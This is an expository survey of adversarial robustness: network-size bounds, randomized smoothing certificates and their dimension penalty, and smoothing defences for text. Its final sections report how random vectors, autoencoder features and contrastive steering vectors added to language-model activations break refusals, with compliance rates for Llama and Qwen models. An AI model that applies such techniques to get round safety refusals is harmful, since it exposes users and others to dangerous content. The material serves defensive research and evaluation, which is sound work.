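The product n times d is about 150 million for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, and about 190 billion for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million. These figures assume that the isoperimetric inequality holds across all d dimensions, which is doubtful for real images. If it holds only over about 20 directions, d in the law becomes roughly 20, and the requirement for CIFAR-10 falls to about a million parameters, which many standard networks already exceed.

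Li and colleagues prove that about n times d parameters are enough for robustness on the training set if the classes are separated and the attacks are shorter than a quarter of the gap. They also find that robustness on new data can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

Their proof places points on a grid in d − 1 dimensions, with neighbouring points at least 2ε apart. It then moves each point very slightly to one side or the other of a flat boundary, and the side determines its label. The flat boundary is perfectly accurate but has almost no margin. A robust boundary has to bend around every point, and each assignment of points to sides requires a different set of bends. The number of assignments is so large that, for some of them, any network with low error under attack needs at least about

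(2ε)^(−(d−1)/6)

parameters. With ε = 0.05 and d = 3,072, this is about 10⁵¹². The theorem assumes that no part of the grid is much rarer in the data than it would be under a uniform distribution. It also relies on an arbitrary pattern of labels over an enormous number of points, and there is no reason to expect such a pattern in photographs. It shows that a wide gap between classes doesn't by itself make a small robust network possible, but it gives no estimate for real image collections.

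Li and colleagues prove that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface with a simple enough mathematical description, a network size exponential in k, apart from a factor of log d in the exponent, is sufficient. The result covers only changes that keep the input on the surface, not the directions off it that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell identified as the main source of trouble.

A lower bound that is also exponential in k applies to some pairs of classes on such surfaces, but it can be very weak. For k = 20, d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, it gives about 12 parameters, multiplied by an unspecified constant, while the upper bound is extremely large. The theorems therefore don't settle whether current image classifiers are too small to be robust. Li and colleagues note that training on attacked pictures can already bring accuracy under attack close to 100% on the CIFAR-10 training set. So these networks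 are large enough to fit the training pictures robustly, but they still fail on many attacked test pictures.

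## Randomized smoothing and its dimension penalty

A proof that a trained network makes no mistake near a given picture has to cover every direction in which the picture could change, which is usually too hard to compute for large networks. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a different classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label. The proof for this classifier works for any underlying network.

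### From votes to a certified radius

Lécuyer and colleagues introduced the method as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius it can guarantee with Gaussian noise. Once the user has chosen a noise strength σ, their algorithm takes four steps:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most frequent label.
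2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The limit has to hold with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh draws are necessary because a label chosen for doing well in one sample would look too good in that same sample.

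Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network labels about 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture "panda". The lower limit p is then 0.99, the inverse normal CDF of p is 2.33, and the certified radius is 1.16. No change of l2 length below 1.16 to the picture can alter the vote's outcome. The noise has an l2 length of about 194, or 167 times the certified radius.

This is a worst-case guarantee for the changes it covers, but it depends on randomly sampled noise. For each picture, the algorithm has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a radius that is too large.

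The network also has to recognise pictures under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy pictures. This training raises p, and therefore the radius, though it does little to increase the margin of a plain network. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, the vote was right on 67% of pictures with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

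### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Let A be the set of all pictures that the network labels "panda". Adding random noise to the original picture x gives a picture in A with probability at least p. An attacker who adds a vector δ of length r to x moves the centre of the noisy pictures to x + δ. The proof finds the largest drop in the probability of A that this shift can cause.

The density of the moved noise at a point, divided by the density of the original noise there, is

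exp(rt/σ² − r²/2σ²)

where t is how far the point lies from x in the direction of δ. Points far ahead of x gain probability from the move, and points far behind x lose it. For a given p, the worst possible A therefore consists of the points that lose the most, which is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, makes this step exact.

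For this half-space to have probability p, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of the new centre, so the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. In the panda example, a change of length 0.5 can at worst reduce the label's share of the votes from 99% to 91%, and a change of length 1 to 63%.

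The proof does not depend on how the network works. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property, since the certificate is a function of p alone. The radius therefore has to allow for the worst network with that p. For any change longer than the radius, Cohen and colleagues construct a network with the same p whose vote that change would alter. Other networks can be much safer than their certificates. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the vote is the same everywhere, but the certified radius can be arbitrarily small.

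The same half-space gave the earlier limit on how far a typical noisy copy of a picture can be from an error. If the network mislabels 1% of the copies, that limit and the certified radius of the vote are both 2.3σ.

### Why noise can prove something about a vote

Random noise almost never lands in a narrow dent in the decision boundary, so a noise test of a plain network would miss the dent, and it has almost no effect on the vote. The network can therefore have an error at a distance of 0.02 from the panda while the vote still has a certified radius of 1.16.

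Averaging also limits how fast the vote shares can change. If p(x) is a label's exact share of the votes at the picture x, then for any network, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. One accurate measurement of the share at x therefore limits the share at every nearby point. Random sampling is good at measuring such an average, although it is bad at finding rare exceptions.

The guarantee applies only to predictions made by the vote. Cohen and colleagues found that 100 noisy copies per picture were enough for everyday predictions on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, which took 0.15 seconds per picture. The vote was right on 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. Strictly, the certificate applies to a vote over infinitely many copies. With finitely many, an attacker can choose a change just inside the radius that nearly ties the vote, which often forces an abstention.

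The proof breaks if the system uses the common shortcut of discarding noisy copies on which the network is unsure and computing the radius from the remaining votes alone. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a filter that discards nine copies out of ten. If one label gets 90% of the remaining votes, putting 0.9 into the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But only 9% of all the copies were both kept and given that label, and moving the picture can also change how many copies the filter keeps. If a single rival label got the other 1% of all the copies, the valid radius is 0.49σ. In a released system with a confidence filter, they found label changes inside radii computed from the remaining votes alone.

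### The sampling ceiling

Even a perfect network can't get an unlimited radius from a finite sample. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the best lower limit with 99.9% confidence is

p = 0.001^(1/n)

For n = 100,000, this is 0.99993, and the certified radius is 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes, and 6σ would take about 7 billion. In 2019, the usual 100,000 draws took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, so at that speed certifying 5σ would take more than seven hours per image.

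This ceiling appears in the ImageNet results. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius the sample can certify is 1.9. Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of the pictures correctly at a radius of 1.5 but none at 2. To certify any at 2, they had to use σ = 1, which lowered the vote's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 57% to 44%.

### Where the dimension enters

The certified l2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), doesn't depend on the input dimension d, so for a given σ and p it is the same for a thumbnail and a large photograph.

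The certified l-infinity radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d, which is smaller than the l2 radius by a factor of √d, because a change of size c in every pixel value has an l2 length of c√d. For Gaussian noise, no calculation from p alone can give a larger radius, since the worst network for such a change is again a half-space classifier with its boundary perpendicular to the change.

The table shows what this means for p = 0.99, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

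| Colour picture | d | l2 radius for σ = 0.5 | l-infinity radius for σ = 0.5 | σ needed to certify 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.16 | 5.4/255 | 0.75 |
| 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 1.16 | 3.1/255 | 1.3 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.16 | 0.76/255 | 5.2 |

For the ImageNet picture, the certificate doesn't cover a change of one brightness step in every value of an 8-bit file. Certifying the usual limit of 8/255 would take noise with a standard deviation σ about five times the full range from black to white. Unanimous votes would help only a little, because the certified ℓ2 radius can't exceed 3.8σ, so σ would still have to be 3.2.

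### Limits for other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that a different noise distribution would suit other norms better. But several papers from 2020 proved that changing the distribution can't help much for l-infinity.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered every possible noise distribution, including ones where the noise in different pixels is related. They require the certificate to hold for any network whenever the winning label leads the runner-up by more than a share δ of the votes. To certify an l-infinity radius of ε, the noise must then have an average variance per pixel value of at least

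ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²)

The proof starts from the fact that the noise has to hide the attacker's change. Otherwise, a network could reliably tell noisy copies of the original picture from noisy copies of the changed one, and give the two pictures different labels. To hide a shift, the noise must be widely spread in its direction. An l-infinity limit of ε allows shifts of l2 length ε√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. By the Pythagorean theorem, the variances needed in these directions add up.

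For an ImageNet picture with ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 0.61. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 18, so the bound is far from exact. But it does establish that the necessary standard deviation grows as √d, as it does for Gaussian noise. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the l2 radius by √d is almost the best possible approach.

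Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, got tighter figures by assuming more. In their theorem, every pixel value receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, and the certificate uses only the vote shares of the top two labels. If these shares are p and 1 − p, the largest l-infinity radius is at most

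σ/√(2d(1 − p))

For p = 0.99, this upper bound is 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√d. With σ = 0.5 on an ImageNet image, no noise covered by the bound can certify a radius above 2.3/255.

The proof of this limit uses a network that adds up the pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent noise changes the sum by about σ√d, but an attacker who raises every value by ε changes it by εd. The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian.

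Some noise shapes are much worse, such as noise drawn uniformly between −b and b in each coordinate. The noisy copies then fill a cube, and when d is large, shifting the cube slightly in every coordinate leaves almost no overlap with its old position. The certified l-infinity radius is therefore below 2b/d, regardless of the votes. For noise with standard deviation 0.5 on an ImageNet picture, this bound is 0.003/255, and even the l2 radius is below 0.005.

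Yang and colleagues (2020) also proved a barrier for l-infinity. Wu and colleagues (2021) then published a limit for l2, which some later papers describe as a certified radius that shrinks as 1/√d. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate it for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. Leaving out a tiny correction, the radius is less than

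5T/√d

where T is the length that a share p of the noise vectors stay below.

T usually grows with d, so the factor 1/√d is misleading on its own. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, T is about σ√d, and the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is 2.6 for a 32 by 32 image and 2.5 for an ImageNet image, while the certified radius is 1.16 for both. The l2 radius shrinks as 1/√d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as d grows, which requires reducing σ as 1/√d. Xia and colleagues hold the total length fixed when they plot the limit.

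### Larger pictures can bear more noise

There is usually no reason to reduce σ as pictures get larger. People can recognise a hummingbird in a 224 by 224 picture even with noise that would make it very hard to recognise at 56 by 56, because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels.

Cohen and colleagues proved this. A smoothed classifier that works on small images with noise of standard deviation σ can be extended to images twice as wide and tall by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels before classifying. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the larger image can take noise of standard deviation 2σ while the network's input after averaging stays the same as before. The certified l2 radius doubles, but so does √d, so the l-infinity radius doesn't change.

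Despite the impossibility results, higher resolution need not make photographs harder to certify. Those results prove that certifying a fixed l-infinity radius requires noise that grows as √d, but the averaging argument proves that pictures can tolerate noise that grows at this rate. For example, certifying a radius of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 picture requires σ = 5.2 at p = 0.99. Averaging blocks of seven by seven pixels gives a 32 by 32 picture with σ = 0.75, which the table lists as the noise required for a picture of that size.

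However, the task is already hard on the small picture. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an l2 radius of 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of test pictures at the smaller radius of 1.5. Averaging also removes the fine detail that makes a large picture easier to classify. A network can do better by using the detail that survives the noise, but the theorem doesn't quantify the improvement.

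Results from 2019 fit this account. At an l2 radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images and 22% of CIFAR-10 images, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. The networks and training sets differed, so resolution may not explain the whole gap. The gain was far smaller than the sevenfold growth in l2 radius needed to keep the l-infinity radius constant.

### Ways round the penalty

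The impossibility results apply to certificates that use only the vote shares and must hold for every network. A method can avoid these limits by measuring something else about the network. Another option is to keep the same formula and make the network better at classifying noisy images.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes the first route. It measures the label's vote share a second time, using only noise vectors below a certain length. The second measurement can rule out the half-space that limits the usual certificate. If the network's boundary were a half-space with p = 0.99, it would lie only 2.3σ from the picture. Typical noise on an ImageNet picture is 388σ long, so about 1% of even the shorter noise vectors would cross that boundary. A network that makes no mistakes on the shorter vectors must have a different boundary, and its certificate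 can be larger.

Li and colleagues prove that, for large enough d, the certified l2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. This is 7.8σ for an ImageNet picture, and it gives an l-infinity radius of 0.02σ in any dimension. The result depends on the kind of noise. Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length, so Li and colleagues use a distribution with the same average squared length but much more variation in length. The relative spread of these lengths is like that of a Gaussian vector in 30 dimensions or fewer.

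The theorem also assumes that the network makes no mistakes on a fixed share of the shortest Gaussian noise vectors, except on a set of probability zero. No finite sample can confirm this. In practice, the method also uses a lower confidence limit for the second vote share, so its certificates remain valid, but the growth with √d is no longer guaranteed. Li and colleagues found that the assumption may nearly hold for many ImageNet images. Their certified radii were consistently larger than the standard ones with the usual 100,000 draws, and increased further with up to 800,000 draws.

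Xia and colleagues split the picture instead. From every block of two by two pixels, some pixels go into one smaller picture and the rest into another. A separate network classifies noisy copies of each, and the system adds up the two sets of vote shares. If the winning label has probabilities p₁ and p₂ in the two halves, the certified radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))/√2

If the top class gets 0.99 of the votes in both halves of the input, the certified radius is 3.3σ instead of 2.3σ, because the attacker has to shift votes in both halves and the lengths of the two changes combine by the Pythagorean theorem.

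The gain is a constant factor of √2, so the radius still depends on dimension in the same way. The gain also requires each half to be as recognisable under the noise as the full picture. If neighbouring pixels carry the same information and the network averages over them perfectly, half the pixels can tolerate only 1/√2 as much noise, and the gain disappears. Xia and colleagues measured improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which by this reasoning would have to come from networks that make imperfect use of the full noisy picture.

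A third approach projects the picture onto a lower-dimensional subspace and smooths it there. Changes perpendicular to the subspace then have no effect, so the certified region extends without limit in those directions. Xia and colleagues credit Pfrommer and colleagues (2023) with a method of this kind that guarantees a larger certified volume. The projected pictures must still be recognisable, and a larger volume doesn't necessarily mean a larger radius. If the subspace includes overall brightness, the l-infinity radius doesn't increase, because an attacker can still raise every pixel value by c, which is a change of length c√d inside the subspace.

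Denoising each copy before the network classifies it has produced larger practical gains. The denoiser and the network together count as one classifier, so the standard proof still applies. Khilji and colleagues confirm that a fixed projection or repair after the noise is safe, unlike a filter that discards copies. Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, a picture generator trained to remove noise. They chose the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ and had the model estimate the clean picture in a single step. Denoising adds no assumptions to the certificate. It raises p, or allows a larger σ for the same p, but the factor of √d remains.

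### Certified accuracy since 2019

A denoised image differs slightly from a natural one because the diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to handle these errors. During training, they used gradients to adjust the noise to maximize the classifier's error on the denoised image. On ImageNet, they used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

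The table gives the share of ImageNet images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The second column converts the l2 radius into an l-infinity radius.

| l2 radius | l-infinity radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
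| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 29% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 1.6/255 | 15% | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

(The 2022 column shows the version with a classifier trained on denoised pictures, as reported in the 2025 paper.)

Certified accuracy at a radius of 3 has more than doubled since 2019, but this radius still corresponds to only a quarter of the usual l-infinity limit. The 2025 figures come from 100 test pictures, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the lead over the 2022 method is less certain than the lead over the 2019 one. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used only 10,000 draws per picture, which lowers the largest certifiable radius to 3.2σ. At a radius of 3 with σ = 1, a picture is certified only if at most three of its 10,000 votes go to other labels.

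On CIFAR-10, their method certified 63% of the images at a radius of 0.5 and 47% at a radius of 1, compared with 43% and 22% in 2019. At a radius of 0.25, a 2019 method that trains directly on attacks against the vote certified 75%, while theirs certified 70%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for CIFAR-10, using the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. At an l1 radius of 3, it reports a certified accuracy of 81%, compared with 29% for the best earlier method it lists. The new method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. A linear approximation at one picture can miss a nearby bend in the decision boundary, so these figures are guarantees in the same sense as the others only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

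Smoothing is no longer the only approach that works on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output never changes by more than the input does. Most layers multiply by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, or shift parts of the picture sideways. For two classes, if the network's score is 0.7 above the threshold, no change shorter than 0.7 can alter the label. The certificate takes one run of the network, has no sampling error, and covers the network itself instead of a vote over noisy copies of the input. Earlier networks of this type typically had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* scales them to between one and two billion and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8%.

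All of these figures include only correctly labelled inputs, which researchers can identify on a test set. In use, nobody knows the right label, and a certified one can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a useless classifier that gets a certificate for every input because it always favours the same label with a probability of 0.75. They stress that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, so an image that has already been attacked can have one too. Publishing the radius may even help attackers by showing them where not to search.

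A certificate for an incoming picture does show that if the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius, the original picture would have received the same label. This is useful only when something limits the attacker to such small changes. Cullen and colleagues point out that rotating or shifting a picture usually changes it by more than the certified radius.

### Smoothing text

Gaussian smoothing needs inputs that can change by small amounts. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a token such as "panda" can't be changed by a small amount. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore argues that the image method can't be applied directly to text.

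Researchers can still smooth the image when a model takes both images and text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the certificates to models that generate text about an image, and reports provable protection against strong attacks. It leaves prompts for future work and describes choosing a suitable distribution for noisy prompts as an open problem.

Discrete noise can give a true worst-case guarantee if the attacker may change only a few words. Suppose a classifier labels many copies of a text, each showing a random 5% of the words, and the most common label wins. An attacker who replaces five words affects only the copies that show at least one of them, which is about 23% of the copies. A label with more than 73% of the votes therefore keeps its majority whatever the five new words are. The proof works for any classifier, but the classifier has to label a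 text from only 5% of its words. With 14 replaced words, more than half of the copies are affected, and no certificate is possible. This limit matters because many attacks on language models add or rewrite whole sentences.

SmoothLLM, a less strict defence from 2023, targets jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes how SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes each one at random, runs the model on all of them and combines the outputs. The model needs no retraining, and a single extra query can make it up to 20 times more robust.

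The certificate for SmoothLLM is a lower bound on the probability that the defence blocks a given attack. It assumes that, for some k, the attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Whether this is true depends on both the attack and the model, and the method does not establish it. The certificate is therefore much weaker than the one for images, which covers every change within the radius and holds for any network.

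*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested the assumption on two attacks, GCG, which uses gradients to find its prompts, and PAIR, which works through the meaning of the prompt. For both, the success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't drop to zero at any particular number. The paper concludes that the assumption rarely holds in practice. It proposes a weaker one, in which the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters have changed, and estimates the decay from data.

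How much the vote helps depends strongly on that probability. Suppose the random changes to each copy have an 80% chance of stopping an attack, independently of the other copies. With a majority vote over 11 copies, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time. If the chance is only 60%, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. If it is 40%, the vote makes things worse, because the attack succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a single copy. An estimate of ε from known attacks can't rule out a new attack that survives in most copies. An attack that relies on the prompt's meaning may do so, since a few misspelled words don't change that meaning.

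## Steering a language model in a random direction

Anyone who runs an open language model can add a small amount of noise to the activations it computes from words, though not to the words themselves. Engineers who steer a model usually choose a vector for its meaning, such as a more formal style, and expect it not to affect safety. High-dimensional geometry seems to support this expectation, and steering with a random vector is the cleanest way to test whether it does.

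Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions and length a, and we add a vector of length 0.75a in a random direction. This vector typically moves the activation by 0.75a/√4,096, or about 1.2% of a, along any one direction chosen beforehand. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses. They computed it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If cancelling a refusal required a push of 10% of a along this direction, fewer than one in 10¹⁷ random vectors would be enough.

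### A thousand random vectors

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered language models in random directions. They used 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without steering, the models complied with none of them. The researchers then drew 1,000 random directions and added each one to the activations at the model's middle layer. They added the same vector at every token of the request and the reply, except special formatting tokens. They set the vector's length to a multiple of the average activation length at that layer. This multiple is called the strength below.

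With Llama-3.1-8B at strength 0.75, 4.6% of the combinations of vector and request produced a harmful answer. With Qwen2.5-7B at strength 0.5, 3.8% did. Steering this strong barely lowers general ability: Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 1%. (These figures come from the version of February 2026. The first version gave higher rates.)

A third language model judged the replies, with instructions to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. The researchers checked 100 replies that it had judged harmful, one for each request, and disagreed with six. The check did not measure how many harmful replies the judge missed, and it gave every request equal weight although some drew harmful replies far more often than others. But the judge would have to be wrong almost every time for the geometric prediction to hold.

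On Llama, requests about fraud and deception succeeded 13% of the time, and those about sexual content or economic harm only 0.1%. Korznikov and colleagues also varied the steering strength and layer for a single request for bomb-making instructions. Llama's compliance rose to 18% at strength 2. Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 3% at strength 0.75 and then fell, because stronger steering made its replies incoherent. Steering at early and middle layers did much more damage than steering at late layers.

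Steering vectors with a harmless meaning were no safer than random ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts, so engineers use them as steering vectors. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features on Llama at strength 0.75 and again found an average compliance of 4.6%, though at layer 19 instead of layer 16. In the single-request experiment, with the layer and strength matched, features succeeded 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions. At least one refusal was broken by 817 of the features. The most harmful feature, whose label concerned modal verbs, broke 35 refusals.

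### The average draw and the luckiest draw

The 4.6% is the chance that one random vector breaks the refusal of one randomly chosen request, and the chance that at least one of several vectors breaks it is much higher. If every draw had a 4.6% chance, 50 independent draws would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. If only one vector in 1,000 breaks a request's refusal, 50 draws would succeed 5% of the time and 1,000 draws 63% of the time. The human check required a reply judged harmful for each of the 100 requests, so for each request, at least one random vector had broken the refusal.

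A developer who uses one fixed vector needs to know how many refusals that vector breaks. Of the 1,000 random vectors, 387 broke at least five refusals on Llama and 313 did on Qwen. If every vector had the same chance of breaking each refusal, the counts would be about 490 and 330. So the failures are spread across a large share of the vectors.

Screening vectors on a handful of requests would miss most of the problem. A vector that makes the model comply with 5% of the requests it would normally refuse has a 60% chance of passing a test of ten such requests chosen at random. Korznikov and colleagues also found that a vector's success in one category of harm poorly predicts its success in another.

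### What the geometric argument leaves out

The 1.2% figure correctly measures movement along one direction, but the whole activation has moved by 75% of its length. Since the added vector is nearly perpendicular to the original activation, the new activation is 1.25 times as long and points 37 degrees away from it. Models of this kind rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them. Everything in the original activation, including whatever signals a harmful request, therefore reaches the next layer at about 80% of its former strength, even if the added vector has no overlap with the refusal direction. At strength 2, this falls to 45%.

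Refusal may also depend on more than one direction. If it depends on 100, a random vector at strength 0.75 typically has a component of length 0.12*a* in the space they span, ten times its typical component along a single direction.

The argument further assumes that the model responds in proportion to the push. Let f(x) measure how strongly the model tends to refuse when the activation is x. For a push of length δ in the direction of a unit vector u,

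f(x + δu) ≈ f(x) + δ g·u + ½δ² uᵀHu

where g is the gradient of f and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how f curves. For a random u, the gradient term averages zero and typically has size δ|g|/√d. High dimension makes it small. The curvature term averages ½δ² times the mean curvature over all d directions, and there is no factor of √d to shrink it. It becomes small only if most directions have little curvature or if positive and negative curvatures cancel.

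For example, suppose the boundary between refusing and complying is 0.1a from the activation and curves towards it in every direction, with a radius of curvature of 2.8a. A random vector at strength 0.75 then typically reaches the boundary, although the vector's component straight towards the boundary is only about 0.012a.

A flat boundary could also produce the measured rates, but it would have to be very close. By the flat-boundary formula for images, a success rate of 4.6% at strength 0.75 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.02a. The boundary would also need a different orientation for different requests. If one shared direction decided every refusal, any vector that made the model comply with a difficult request would also make it comply with all the easier ones. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency toward this pattern.

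Text generation can amplify a small effect, because a model usually signals a refusal in the first few words of its reply and then continues from what it has already written. In some of the harmful replies, Llama opened with a disclaimer but still gave the forbidden content.

### How much the refusal direction explains

Researchers disagree about how steering weakens refusals. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful autoencoder features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine of 0.027, compared with a typical size of 0.016 for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Among the seven most harmful features, four cosines were positive and three were negative. If these features worked by directly cancelling the refusal signal, the signs should agree. They conclude that steering interferes with refusal in a more complicated, nonlinear way.

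Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion for vectors built from examples in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They made each contrastive vector by averaging the activations for answers that show a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and subtracting the average for answers that show its opposite. Across six models, these vectors raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour.

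In five of the six models, a vector's cosine to the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in its effect on an attack that makes the reply begin with a set phrase. The attack became more successful with vectors pointing against the refusal direction and less successful with vectors pointing along it. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine accounted for only 2% of the variation. The regressions use only about nine vectors per model, judging by the published p-values.

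The same study contains evidence against a purely geometric explanation. When Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, the vectors' average effect on attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers recreate the missing component. Vectors that oppose the refusal direction may also tend to oppose other important directions, so the cosine could predict the harm without causing most of it.

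These results are compatible with those of Korznikov and colleagues. Contrastive vectors overlap with the refusal direction to different degrees, which can explain why some do more harm than others. But random vectors and autoencoder features have almost no overlap with it, and they still make the model comply with a few per cent of the requests it would otherwise refuse. The cosine similarity at the layer where a vector is added also doesn't show how later layers process it.

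### A component that can be removed

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learned a direction for a given steering vector instead of relying on a known refusal direction. Their method searches for a direction whose removal makes the steered model more likely to begin its replies to harmful requests with a refusal. The vector must keep its intended effect, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests than before.

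The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests over seven attack settings and three steered behaviours.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average, the cleaned vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. They also worked against three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Removing several learned directions was not clearly better than removing one. Li and Kasneci conclude that steering vectors harm safety largely through a separate component that contributes little to the intended effect.

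The search may have found a useful push towards refusal rather than a harmful part to take out, because removing a vector's component along a unit direction r is the same as adding a push along −r. If r has a cosine of 0.3 with the steering vector, the push is 30% as long as the vector, and the result still has a cosine of 0.95 with the original. But 91% of r's squared length is perpendicular to the steering vector, and in high dimension that part can point in a great many directions. The training objective rewards refusal even above the normal level, and on both Qwen models the success rate fell below that of the unsteered model. The method is useful either way, but its effectiveness is weaker evidence about what causes the harm.

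Li and Kasneci also report that steering Llama in either direction could do harm. This is a sign of nonlinearity, because if the response were linear, reversing a vector that weakens refusals would strengthen them. The success rate of an attack that forbids the usual refusal phrases rose by 37 percentage points at a multiplier of 1.5 and by 13 points at −1.5. These figures combine three steering vectors, so part of the rise could come from different vectors doing harm in opposite directions. Steering the Qwen models mostly did harm in only one direction. Li and Kasneci trained their method at small multipliers because the response is roughly linear there.

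### Sharply curved directions

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated the curvature. They measured how the probability of a chosen first word, such as the "I" that begins many refusals, changes with the steering vector, and computed the matrix of second derivatives. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. Each estimate used only 12 prompts.

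Only 1% to 5% of a contrastive vector's squared length lay in the 15 most strongly curved directions, called sharp directions, but this sharp part had a large effect on the generated text. One set of vectors, meant to make models refuse more, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, the same vectors raised the rate to between 88% and 98%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original vectors lowered the rate from 62% to between 24% and 52%, and the vectors without the sharp part raised it to about 75%.

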